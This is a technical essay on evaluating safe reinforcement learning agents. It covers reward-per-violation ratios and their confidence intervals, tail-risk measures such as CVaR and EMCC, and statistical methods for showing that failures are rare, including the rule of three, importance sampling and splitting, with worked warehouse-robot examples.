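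Suppose algorithms X and Y each have two runs, and every run earns a total reward of 5,000. X has 5 violations in one run and 15 in the other, while Y has 9 in both. X's reward per violation is 1,000 in one run and 333 in the other, an average of 667, while Y's is 556 in both. X ranks first, even though it committed 20 violations to Y's 18 for the same reward. Dividing total reward by total violations gives the right order, with 500 for X and 556 for Y. Averaging the ratios favours erratic algorithms because a run with unusually few violations raises the average more than a run with unusually many lowers it.

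Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, used simulations to compare the average of individual ratios with the ratio of the averages. The average of individual ratios was biased and could be much more variable. Discarding the most extreme ratios reduced the variability but not the bias. The confidence intervals for this average were accurate under fewer conditions with 500 observations than with 20, because a larger sample narrows the interval without removing the bias.

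The ranking can also depend on whether the ratio uses averages or maxima. In the TU-Recovery training results from Wang and colleagues, SL led on the ratio of averages and GC led on the ratio of maxima. SL's lead was only about 0.2%, so without a confidence interval it is effectively a tie.

### Confidence intervals for ratios

The classic way to calculate an interval for a ratio is Fieller's method, which dates from 1940. As Franz explains it, one takes a candidate ratio ρ, calculates

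average reward − ρ × average violations,

and tests whether the result differs significantly from zero. The interval contains every ρ for which it does not. This expression is also the agent's score at a penalty of ρ per violation, so the interval covers all the penalties at which the agent's true penalised score could plausibly be zero.

Suppose B earns exactly 50 in each of 100 episodes and commits one violation in each of ten episodes. Its reward per violation is 500, and Fieller's 95% interval runs from about 310 to 1,220. A common shortcut, the Taylor method, treats the ratio as a linear function of the two averages and gives a symmetrical interval of about 205 to 795. That would suggest B's ratio is clearly below 1,000, but Fieller's interval includes 1,000.

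A had one violation in 100 episodes, so its true violation rate could be very close to zero and its true ratio could be very large. Fieller's interval for A therefore has no upper limit, and the only positive ratios it excludes are those below about 340.

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any method unable to produce unlimited intervals can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. Fieller's method can produce them, but they look like a fault, and the paper suggests this may be the main reason researchers often use ad hoc methods instead. When Franz reanalysed one published ratio, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method he applied gave less than 10.

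Many researchers would instead use a bootstrap. In the standard version, they draw a new sample of episodes at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ratio. They do this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With A's single violation, about 37% of the new samples would contain no violation, which leaves the ratio undefined. If the original test had no violations, none of the new samples would either.

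Franz instead recommends Hwang's bootstrap, which resamples the test statistic from Fieller's method and can produce unbounded intervals. In his simulations it was as accurate as Fieller's method when samples were large enough, but all the bootstrap methods gave slightly overconfident intervals with fewer than 15 observations. In a comparison of training algorithms, each training run is one observation, and most of the experiments described so far used three to ten.

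Franz considers the Taylor method and the standard bootstrap acceptable if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. If violations are rare and independent, the relative standard error of a count of n is about 1 / √n, so this rule requires at least ten violations, for which A would need about 1,000 episodes.

With only one or two violations, even Fieller's method is doubtful, because it assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events, is then a better choice. One observed violation is consistent with an expected count from 0.025 to 5.6. If the total reward is steady at 1,000, A's ratio could be anywhere from about 180 to 39,500.

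### Alternatives to the ratio

The simplest alternative is to plot both numbers, with violations on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. The common ranking rules are then easy to see:

- The ratio is the slope of a line from the origin to the agent's point.
- A budget is a vertical line, and the highest point on or to the left of it wins.
- With a fixed penalty, one draws a line through each point with a slope equal to the penalty. The agent whose line meets the vertical axis highest wins.
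- One agent dominates another if its point is higher and no further right, or further left and no lower.

Subtracting 6 from every agent's reward moves all the points down by the same distance. This changes their slopes from the origin but none of the other comparisons.

| Rule | What someone must choose | Best warehouse policy | Can a fixed charge change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per violation | Nothing | A | Yes |
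| Fixed penalty | The penalty | A, B or C | No |
| Best return within a budget | The budget | B, if the budget is 0.2 | No |
| Dominance | Nothing | No winner | No |

Dominance is the hardest rule to dispute, but it often fails to produce a single winner. When Ramanujam and colleagues compared eight algorithms in eight settings, dominance left one algorithm in two settings, two algorithms in three settings, and four or five in the other three. Wang and colleagues fell back on the ratio when dominance left more than one algorithm, but this brings back all the ratio's weaknesses.

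Choosing the agent with the highest return within a budget always gives a ranking if at least one agent qualifies, but exceeding the budget by a tiny amount disqualifies an agent. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on dead-ends. They adjusted each method's risk threshold until all the methods were about equally safe in testing, then compared returns directly. This seems one of the fairest ways to compare methods, but it requires extra training runs and a setting that reliably controls each method's safety.

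### Counting tasks completed safely

For tasks with a clear end point, another alternative is to count the episodes that are both successful and safe, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* does with its *safe goal count*. The cost budget in its experiments is 5, so an episode with five steps in a prohibited area still counts as safe.

In the two-room version of the task, averaged over ten runs, PPO-Lagrangian reached the goal 8,856 times, but only about 5 of those episodes were within budget. TRPO-PID ended training with a cost of zero but reached the goal only 20 times. The paper's own method, SafeDSR, reached the goal 3,534 times, 2,147 of them within budget. A count of goals would rank PPO-Lagrangian first and the final cost would rank TRPO-PID first, but only SafeDSR regularly reached the goal within budget. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, since the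 researchers tuned SafeDSR and used default settings for the established algorithms.

However, a safe goal count does not fall when an agent commits violations. In the one-room version, a simpler method called SafeDQN had 8,139 safe successes, while TRPO-PID had 6,035. But SafeDQN also had 7,794 successes that exceeded the budget (49% of its successful episodes), compared with 834 (12%) for TRPO-PID. Using a rate instead of a total would help, because by the end of training more than 80% of TRPO-PID's episodes were safe successes, compared with about 70% of SafeDQN's.

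Tests of language-model agents use similar measures, usually with no allowance for violations. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), which tests agents that operate websites, reports the share of tasks completed and the share completed with no violations. The difference is the share completed with at least one violation. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, reports the share of episodes that are both successful and safe, and the share that are safe but incomplete. An agent that never acts would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

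The most useful version would combine the two and publish counts of safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. Readers could then calculate the success rate, the violation probability and the number of successes per violating episode.

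## Do averages hide the most severe failures?

Violation rates, rewards per violation and counts of safe successes all treat violations as equally bad. In the warehouse, policy A enters a walkway once in 100 episodes on average, and policy B once in ten. Suppose A crosses at full speed, so each of its violations does 10,000 units of damage, while each of B's does 100. A's expected damage per episode is then 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units and B's is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so A does ten times as much damage on average despite committing a tenth as many violations.

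A designer can correct this by setting the cost to the amount of damage instead of 1 per unsafe step. But robot A would still have the same average cost as a robot that does exactly 100 units of damage in every episode. If 100 units is a scraped shelf and 10,000 is a broken leg, few people would consider the two robots equally safe.

### Size and duration of violations

Some papers report how far agents exceed the budget as well as how often, which can show differences that violation rates miss. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* defines *violation magnitude* as the average of C − d over the episodes whose cost C exceeds the budget d. The paper compares its controller with an older one, using the same learning algorithm (DDPG), on a task in which a car-like robot pushes a box. The violation rates were similar, with 47% of training episodes over budget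 for the paper's controller and 52% for the older one, but the violation magnitude was 2.88 for the paper's controller and 7.25 for the older one.

The published magnitudes don't seem to follow the stated definition, though. With a plain Lagrangian method on the same task, 65.5% of episodes exceeded the budget of 25, and the magnitude was 12.53. If that were the average excess in violating episodes, the average cost over all episodes could be at most 25 + 0.655 × 12.53 = 33.2, but the reported average is 35.0. The numbers fit if the excess was averaged over all episodes, with safe ones counted as zero. In that case, violating episodes exceeded the budget by an average of about 14 with the older controller and 6 with the new one, so the comparison still holds.

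Total cost also doesn't show how the unsafe steps are arranged. A cost of 40 could come from 40 brief contacts or from one stay of 40 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long stay is more harmful and also teaches the agent less about where the boundary is. They propose a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC:

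1. In each training episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes that the algorithm collects between updates.
3. Average the worst 10% of the batches, separately for each third of training.

Eckel and his co-authors tested five algorithms, with three seeds each, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and one of their own, Circle2D. In Circle2D, an agent has 50 steps to get as close as it can to the centre of a prohibited circle. On the hardest of its four levels, CPO and a risk-averse method called WCSAC both had a training cost rate of 0.11 per step, but in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, or runs of about 10 and 25 unsafe steps. The true gap is probably larger, because CPO's value is the worst of the ten episodes in each batch, while WCSAC's batches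 contain only one episode.

On one of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, cost rate and EMCC ranked a pair of algorithms in opposite orders. SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a cost multiplier to the standard algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC), had about twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.17) but a lower EMCC in the last third of training (0.21 against 0.58).

A low EMCC alone is weak evidence of safety. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values late in training on three of the four Circle2D levels because it crossed the circle by the shortest route. That still took about 9 unsafe steps per episode, when the limit was 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. A measure of duration is also wrong for collisions. If A's 10,000-unit accident lasts one step of a 1,000-step episode, it adds a run of only 0.001.

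### Five ways to describe bad outcomes

Let X be the damage in an episode, and suppose that no episode has more than one violation. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, discuss the first four of these measures:

- **Chance constraint:** P(X > x) ≤ δ. Damage may exceed a limit x with probability at most δ.
- **Value at risk (VaR)** at the 95% level: the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ 0.95. At least 95% of episodes have no more damage than this.
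- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** over the worst 5%: the average damage in the worst 5% of episodes.
- **Exponential utility:** (1/β) × log E(exp(βX)), where β (beta) sets the aversion to risk. As β approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the worst case. The logarithm only converts the result back into units of damage.
- **Worst case:** the largest damage that has any chance of happening.

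| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any damage | 1% | 10% |
| Average damage | 100 | 10 |
| VaR at the 95% level | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.001 | 5,399 | 10.5 |
| Worst case | 10,000 | 100 |

A's value at risk is 0 because 99% of its episodes do no damage, however large the accidents in the other 1% are. Chance constraints can also miss the severity of rare accidents. A constraint requiring no damage in at least 95% of episodes accepts A and rejects B, while one allowing damage above 1,000 in at most 0.5% of episodes does the opposite. Chow and colleagues consider value at risk most useful when there is a clear failure state, such as hitting an obstacle. That seems right if one collision is about as bad as another.

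CVaR does reflect A's accidents. The worst 5% of A's episodes are the 1% with damage of 10,000 and another 4% with none, so their average damage is 2,000. The result depends on the chosen fraction: A's CVaR is 1,000 over the worst 10% and 10,000 over the worst 1%. Exponential utility depends even more on its setting. With β = 0.0001 instead of 0.001, A's score drops from 5,399 to 170, and few people would have an opinion about which β is right. The worst case has no setting to choose, but A would still score 10,000 if its accident happened once in a million episodes.

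An exponential can also make severe failures count for less. The survival method of Milosevic and colleagues gives a violation of size c the weight exp(−λc), and once that weight is close to zero, further damage hardly changes it. With λ = 0.001, the average of exp(−λX) is 0.990 for both A and B. If A's accidents became ten times as severe, its expected damage would rise from 100 to 1,000, but this average would still be 0.990. Milosevic and colleagues prove more generally that their survival statistic can stay fixed while expected cost grows without limit.

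### Training against the worst outcomes

The worst 5% of episodes are a moving target during training, because they change whenever the policy does. The usual solution is a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR = the minimum over ν of [ν + E(max(0, X − ν)) / 0.05].

For B, ν (nu) = 0 gives 200 and ν = 100 gives the minimum, 100. The ν that gives the minimum is always the value at risk.

Chow and his co-authors replace expected cost with this expression in a Lagrangian method. They prove that their algorithms, which adjust ν, the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together, converge to locally optimal policies. The agent must also track its accumulated cost, since further cost affects CVaR only once the total passes ν.

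The approach was tested on a purchasing problem. At each step the price either doubles, with probability 0.65, or halves, and the buyer can either buy at that price or pay a small charge to wait. One set of agents had to keep the average cost in the worst 5% of cases to 3 or less. Another had a chance constraint, which allowed a cost of 3 or more in at most 5% of cases. The results are averages over 10,000 simulated runs of each trained policy.

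| Training method | Risk limit | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | None | 1.177 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient | Chance constraint | 1.994 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic | None | 1.113 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.343 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic | Chance constraint | 1.817 | 4.006 |

With the CVaR limit, the policy-gradient agent's worst outcomes improved by 55%, but its average cost rose by 70%. The actor-critic agent's worst outcomes improved nearly as much, with a 21% rise in average cost. Both agents were more cautious than necessary, which Chow and his co-authors attribute to the algorithms settling on locally optimal policies.

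In the last row, the chance constraint lowered the actor-critic agent's value at risk from 3.22 to 2.30, so the agent met its limit, but its average cost in the worst 5% of cases rose from 3.33 to 4.01. Policy A is a theoretical example of this effect, and here a training algorithm produced it.

Chance constraints are also awkward to train on. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) wanted a simulated nuclear plant to stay within two temperature limits for all 2,250 steps of an episode, with high probability. They used the usual shortcut of limiting the expected number of violations, but discounted the count so that later violations mattered less. With a discount factor of 0.9974, guaranteeing a 95% chance of a fully safe episode under their formula would mean limiting the expected discounted count to about 0.000065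 per temperature limit. Much of that strictness is needed to compensate for the discounting.

Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) applies CVaR to neural-network agents. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), a network learns to estimate the whole distribution of future cost, not just its average. The algorithm increases the weight on cost whenever the estimated CVaR is over the limit.

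The simpler version of WCSAC assumes that future cost follows a normal distribution. CVaR is then the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations for the worst 5%, or 2.67 for the worst 1%. For policy A, whose damage has a standard deviation of 995, this gives about 2,150 for the worst 5%, close to the true 2,000. For the worst 1% it gives about 2,750, but the true value is 10,000.

Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in a toy game about spies, who leave traces on every mission. In one variant, spies who collect too little information retire early, so total cost clusters around two values. With CVaR over the worst 10%, the version that assumes a normal distribution exceeded its limit in this variant. A second version, which learns the distribution's quantiles directly, stayed within the limit at every risk level they tried.

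Other researchers' tests of WCSAC are less encouraging. When Eckel and his co-authors trained it on CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, it stayed within the limit on all four levels of Circle2D. But on the three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its average cost was between 42 and 93, against a limit of 25. On the goal-driving task, its return was −5.1, compared with 25.7 for SAC-Lagrangian, whose average cost was 57.

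*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) suggests one reason. WCSAC sets its penalty weight from the network's own estimate of risk, so the penalty stays too weak if the network underestimates the tail early in training. The paper's method instead sets the weight from the costs of completed episodes. But an agent that is too cautious and avoids anything uncertain may never discover a route that is both safe and rewarding. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the CVaR limit but guides exploration with optimistic estimates of reward and cost.

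### Agents that are safe on average

An agent with a low average cost can still have severe episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and called it *tail-safe* if the ten worst episodes had an average cost within the usual budget of 25. No algorithm was tail-safe on any task they reported. The average cost of the ten worst episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

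In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, however, the average cost was also over budget, so the problem was already visible in the average. The exception was CPO on the easiest task, where the average cost was 19 but the average over the worst tenth was 139.

A later box-pushing experiment gives a more extreme case. The cost of the researchers' own algorithm, OQ-SAC, averaged 20 across all episodes and 204 in the worst tenth. Since costs are never negative, the worst-tenth average can be at most ten times the overall average, so practically all of this agent's cost came from a tenth of its episodes.

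Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether training could bring the tail cost within budget without greatly reducing the return. On navigation tasks with many hazards, they tried four families of stricter constraint in 38 training runs. These included adding the remaining budget to the agent's state and penalising the estimated CVaR of each action. As the constraints tightened, returns fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost on the main task stayed above about 130.

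The results were much better on four of Safety-Gymnasium's running tasks with a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe with every seed on three of them and with four of five seeds on the fourth. On the two-legged Half Cheetah, it had a return of 2,868 and no cost, while SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 3,255 and a worst-tenth cost of 597.

However, a version of OQ-SAC that penalised only average cost was also tail-safe on both tasks where it was tested, so penalising the tail does not explain the difference. The researchers explain this by arguing that tails are controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. When they ran OQ-SAC for 200 episodes on each of several tasks, every Half Cheetah episode was safe, with a median return of 2,931. On a button-pressing task, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of these safe episodes had high returns.

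This explanation is plausible, but the type of task could also explain the results, because every success was a running task and every failure was a navigation task. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on one navigation task, with a single seed. As the number of hazards rose from one to four to eight, the return stayed near 27 while the worst-tenth cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. Even with one hazard, the result wasn't tail-safe, so the experiment didn't find the point at which control becomes possible.

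### Risk in the reward or in a separate cost

WCSAC limits the tail of a separate cost, while other methods apply CVaR to the return itself. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2020) trains policies to maximise the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Chow et al. used a similar approach in a simulation of online advertising, where the only bad outcome is a user who rarely clicks. A limit on the worst 5% of returns raised the average number of clicks in that 5% from 0.037 to 0.126, but the overall average fell from 0.396 to 0.287.

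Averaging the worst 5% of returns reveals an agent's harm only if the return includes that harm. If the return counts only deliveries, policy A earns 10 in every episode, so its worst 5% also average 10 and its accidents don't show. If the designer subtracts damage from the return, the average over the worst 5% becomes −1,990 for A and −50 for B.

As with any single reward, this approach needs no separate limit on cost. But a low return can have harmless causes. If the warehouse sometimes runs out of stock, those episodes may make up most of the worst 5%, and the agent will learn to avoid lost sales instead of injuries. A separate cost prevents this confusion but leaves variation in the return unpenalized, which is usually acceptable when the question is about safety.

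### Whole episodes or single steps

CVaR over whole episodes can recommend a plan at the start and then recommend abandoning it halfway, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose a robot finds an aisle blocked in 10% of episodes. It can back out, which always does 30 units of damage, or squeeze through, which does 200 units 5% of the time and none otherwise. At the start of an episode, a plan to squeeze through has a 0.5% chance of causing damage, so its CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes is 20. A plan to back out has a CVaR of 30, so the robot should plan to squeeze through. But once the robot is at the blocked aisle, the worst 5% of outcomes from squeezing through all do 200 units of damage, so the CVaR of squeezing through is 200, compared with 30 for backing out. By the same measure, the robot should now back out.

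The algorithms from Chow et al. stick to the original plan because they keep ν fixed throughout the episode. With ν = 0, the robot at the aisle compares expected damage of 10 from squeezing through with 30 from backing out. Its plan stays consistent only because it doesn't reassess its risk at that point.

The alternative is to apply the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) sets out this recursion. At the blocked aisle, backing out is the better choice, with a risk of 30. The risk at the start is then the CVaR of a 10% chance of 30, which is also 30, so the plan and the later decision agree. *An Approximate Solution Method for Large Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2012) shows that with this recursion, under mild conditions, at least one optimal policy needs neither randomness nor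 a memory of past costs, so standard solution methods still work.

However, the resulting numbers are hard to interpret. Measured from the start, squeezing through has a step-by-step risk of 200, although the average damage in the worst 5% of episodes is only 20. The recursion takes the worst 5% of outcomes within the worst 5% of situations, and this pessimism can build up over many steps.

Recent work has made step-by-step measures easier to use in learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) combines them with Q-learning for problems too large for a table. Wang and Delage (2025), in *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*, extend them to long-run averages, which suit a machine that runs continuously and so has no "worst 5% of episodes". Wang and Delage prove that their planning algorithm and one of their two learning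 algorithms converge to the best policy, and they confirm in experiments that the other learning algorithm converges.

Whole-episode CVaR seems preferable for reporting results when a task has episodes, because a tester can calculate it from the recorded total cost of each episode. It may differ from the quantity used in training. WCSAC, for example, limits the discounted future cost from each state it visits, so an agent can meet its training constraint and still have high total costs in its worst episodes.

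### Estimating a tail from a few bad episodes

The results from Tetteh and Fleming rest on ten tail episodes per policy, and they list this among their limitations. The problem is worse for rarer failures. If a tester runs policy A for 100 episodes, the estimated CVaR over the worst 5% is the average damage of the five worst:

| Accidents in the test | Chance | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
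| 1 | 37% | 2,000 |
| 2 | 18% | 4,000 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 6,000 or more |

In more than a third of tests, A would appear to be perfectly safe.

Researchers often choose a larger fraction, such as the worst half, which gives a steadier estimate. But A's CVaR over the worst half of its episodes is 200, only twice its average, so the larger fraction hides most of what CVaR was meant to show.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, which extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes to worse ones that rarely appear in the data. This could work well for a robot whose collisions range from gentle to violent, because the gentle ones help predict the violent ones. It would not help with A, which does either no damage or 10,000 units.

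*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Cantelli's inequality to bound value at risk from only the mean and standard deviation, which avoids estimating the tail directly. At the 95% level, the bound is the mean plus 4.36 standard deviations, or about 4,440 for A and 141 for B. The bound is a better guide to these two policies than value at risk itself, because A's accidents raise its standard deviation even though they lie beyond the 95% point.

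The paper reports that estimators based on CVaR or on counting violations become unreliable when violations are few, while its own estimator remains stable. However, it claims this stability for tasks with frequent costs, and A's costs are infrequent. In the 37% of tests without an accident, A's average damage, standard deviation and Cantelli bound would all be zero.

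## How many trials does it take to show that a failure is rare?

A test with no violations rules out very high violation rates, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate that remains plausible.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy has a violation probability of p and its episodes are independent. The chance that n episodes in a row contain no violation is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out every value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit is therefore the p at which

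(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

After 100 clean episodes, the limit is about 3%. If each warehouse policy commits at most one violation per episode, this rules out policy B, which has a 10% chance of a violation in each episode and would produce 100 clean episodes about once in 38,000 tests. It doesn't show that a policy is better than A, which has a 1% chance and would produce 100 clean episodes in 37% of tests. It takes 299 clean episodes to show that the probability of a violation is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

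Good policies often fail a test that allows no violations. A policy with a true violation probability of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would still commit at least one violation in 26% of 299-episode tests. A longer test can support the same limit while allowing at most one violation in 473 episodes, or two in 628. But the tester has to choose the length in advance, because extending the test after every violation gives bad policies extra chances to pass.

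### Estimating the rate

Estimating a rate takes more data than putting a limit on it. The relative standard error of a count of x violations is about 1/√x, so reducing the error to 10% takes 100 violations, or 10,000 episodes for A. About a third of such tests would still miss the true rate by more than 10%. To be within 10% with 95% confidence, a tester needs (1.96 / 0.1)² ≈ 384 violations, or about 38,000 episodes.

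An exact interval is the safest choice when there are few violations. The upper end of an exact 95% binomial interval is the violation probability at which the observed number of violations or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the probability at which that number or more would occur 2.5% of the time. A Poisson interval applies the same idea to a count with no fixed maximum, such as the number of violations in an hour.

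| Violations | Episodes | Binomial interval | Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 to 3.6% | 0 to 3.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.84% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The first row has an upper limit of 3.6%, not 3%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end.

### Test lengths for cars and aircraft

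The most severe failures are often the rarest, so they need the longest tests. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far and for how long self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to human drivers in the United States. The times assume a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate: 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (human rate: 190 per 100 million miles) |
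|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The first row is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. In the last row, cars that really are 20% safer have an 80% chance of passing. If they were only 5% safer, showing a lower death rate would take 215 billion miles. Measuring the crash rate takes far fewer test miles than measuring the death rate.

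Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about critical software by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

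Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. A frequently quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give an airliner an even chance of surviving another billion. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

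Someone who starts with a strong belief that the software is reliable can claim more, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief. In one example, an observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing has to believe from the start that the median is a million hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long testers would wait for one failure if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing faster than real time shortens the wait in proportion. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy falls to 16 days. But a flight controller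 receives about ten inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity to keep up, so tests can't run much faster than real time.

### Weighting a harder test

Another way to save time is to make dangerous situations more common in the test than in reality, then correct for this in the calculation. This is *importance sampling*. Let P(s) be the real probability of situation s, q(s) its probability in the test, and f(s) the chance that the policy commits a violation in it. The true violation probability is

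p = Σ P(s) f(s) = Σ q(s) × [P(s) / q(s)] × f(s).

The second sum is an average over test episodes in which each violation counts as W = P(s) / q(s) instead of 1. To estimate it, the tester adds up the weights W of the episodes with violations and divides by the total number of episodes. The estimate is correct on average as long as every situation in which the policy can fail has some chance of appearing in the test.

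Suppose an aisle is blocked in 2% of episodes, and policy A commits a violation in half of those episodes and no others. A tester blocks the aisle in 50% of test episodes, so each violation has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. A test of 100 episodes produces 25 violations on average, which gives an estimate of 25 × 0.04 / 100 = 1%, the correct rate. The relative standard error is about 17%. Ordinary testing would need about 3,300 episodes to reach the same precision.

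The method can give badly wrong estimates if the tester misjudges which conditions are dangerous. Suppose another robot has the same problem with blocked aisles but also slides into a walkway whenever the floor is wet. The floor is wet in 0.5% of episodes, so the robot's true failure rate is 1.5%. The tester thinks wet floors are harmless and includes them in only one test episode in 10,000, which gives each of those episodes a weight of 50. About 99% of 100-episode tests contain no wet floor, and their estimates average about 1%. In most of the others, a single wet floor raises the estimate to about 51%. The average over all tests is still 1.5%, but almost every tester would get an estimate that is too low and see nothing in the data to suggest a problem.

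*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem *under-coverage*. An interval based on the observed weights cannot account for a large weight that the test never drew. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a finite number of samples, which partly addresses this.

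Long episodes make the weights harder to control. If the tester changes the probabilities at every step, the weight of an episode is the product of the ratios at all its steps. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 21,000.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

*Splitting*, also known as subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events. For a collision with a person, the stages might be coming within 2 metres, within 1 metre, within half a metre, and making contact. *SCARCE* (2026) sets out the standard formula, in which the failure probability is the product of the conditional probabilities:

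p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1) × … × P(failure given the stage before).

If each of the four probabilities is 10%, a collision happens once in 10,000 episodes. A tester can simulate 1,000 episodes, start 1,000 new simulations from those that came within 2 metres, and continue in the same way. If the simulations at each stage are independent, these 4,000 runs estimate the collision probability with a relative standard error of about 19%. Ordinary simulation would need about 280,000 episodes for the same precision. Each further factor of ten in rarity adds one more stage, so the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p instead of with 1/p.

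Splitting needs a measure of how close an episode came to failing, and it can miss failures that develop differently from the early near misses. If most first-stage near misses happen at blocked aisles, the later stages may explore only blocked aisles and never reach other kinds of collision. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe how samples get trapped this way, and choose the intermediate stages so that samples survive in several directions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling and reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Its tests are numerical examples from reliability engineering, where the tester can calculate how close each sample came to failure.

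### Learning where an agent fails

A reliable agent fails too rarely to show which situations the test should emphasise. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, therefore used data left over from training, when earlier versions of the same agent failed more often. They trained a network on this data to predict the probability of failure f(s) from the starting conditions. They tested the method on a simulated car that fails if it hits a wall and a simulated humanoid that fails if it falls over.

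To find a failure, they drew many random starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling with q(s) proportional to P(s)√f(s), where q(s) is the probability of sampling starting condition s, P(s) is its normal probability, and f(s) is its predicted probability of failure. They prove that this choice gives the lowest variance when f is accurate. If f(s) is 100 times as high for one starting condition as for another, the ratio of q(s) to P(s) is ten times as high.

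| Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure of the car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a failure of the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the car's failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

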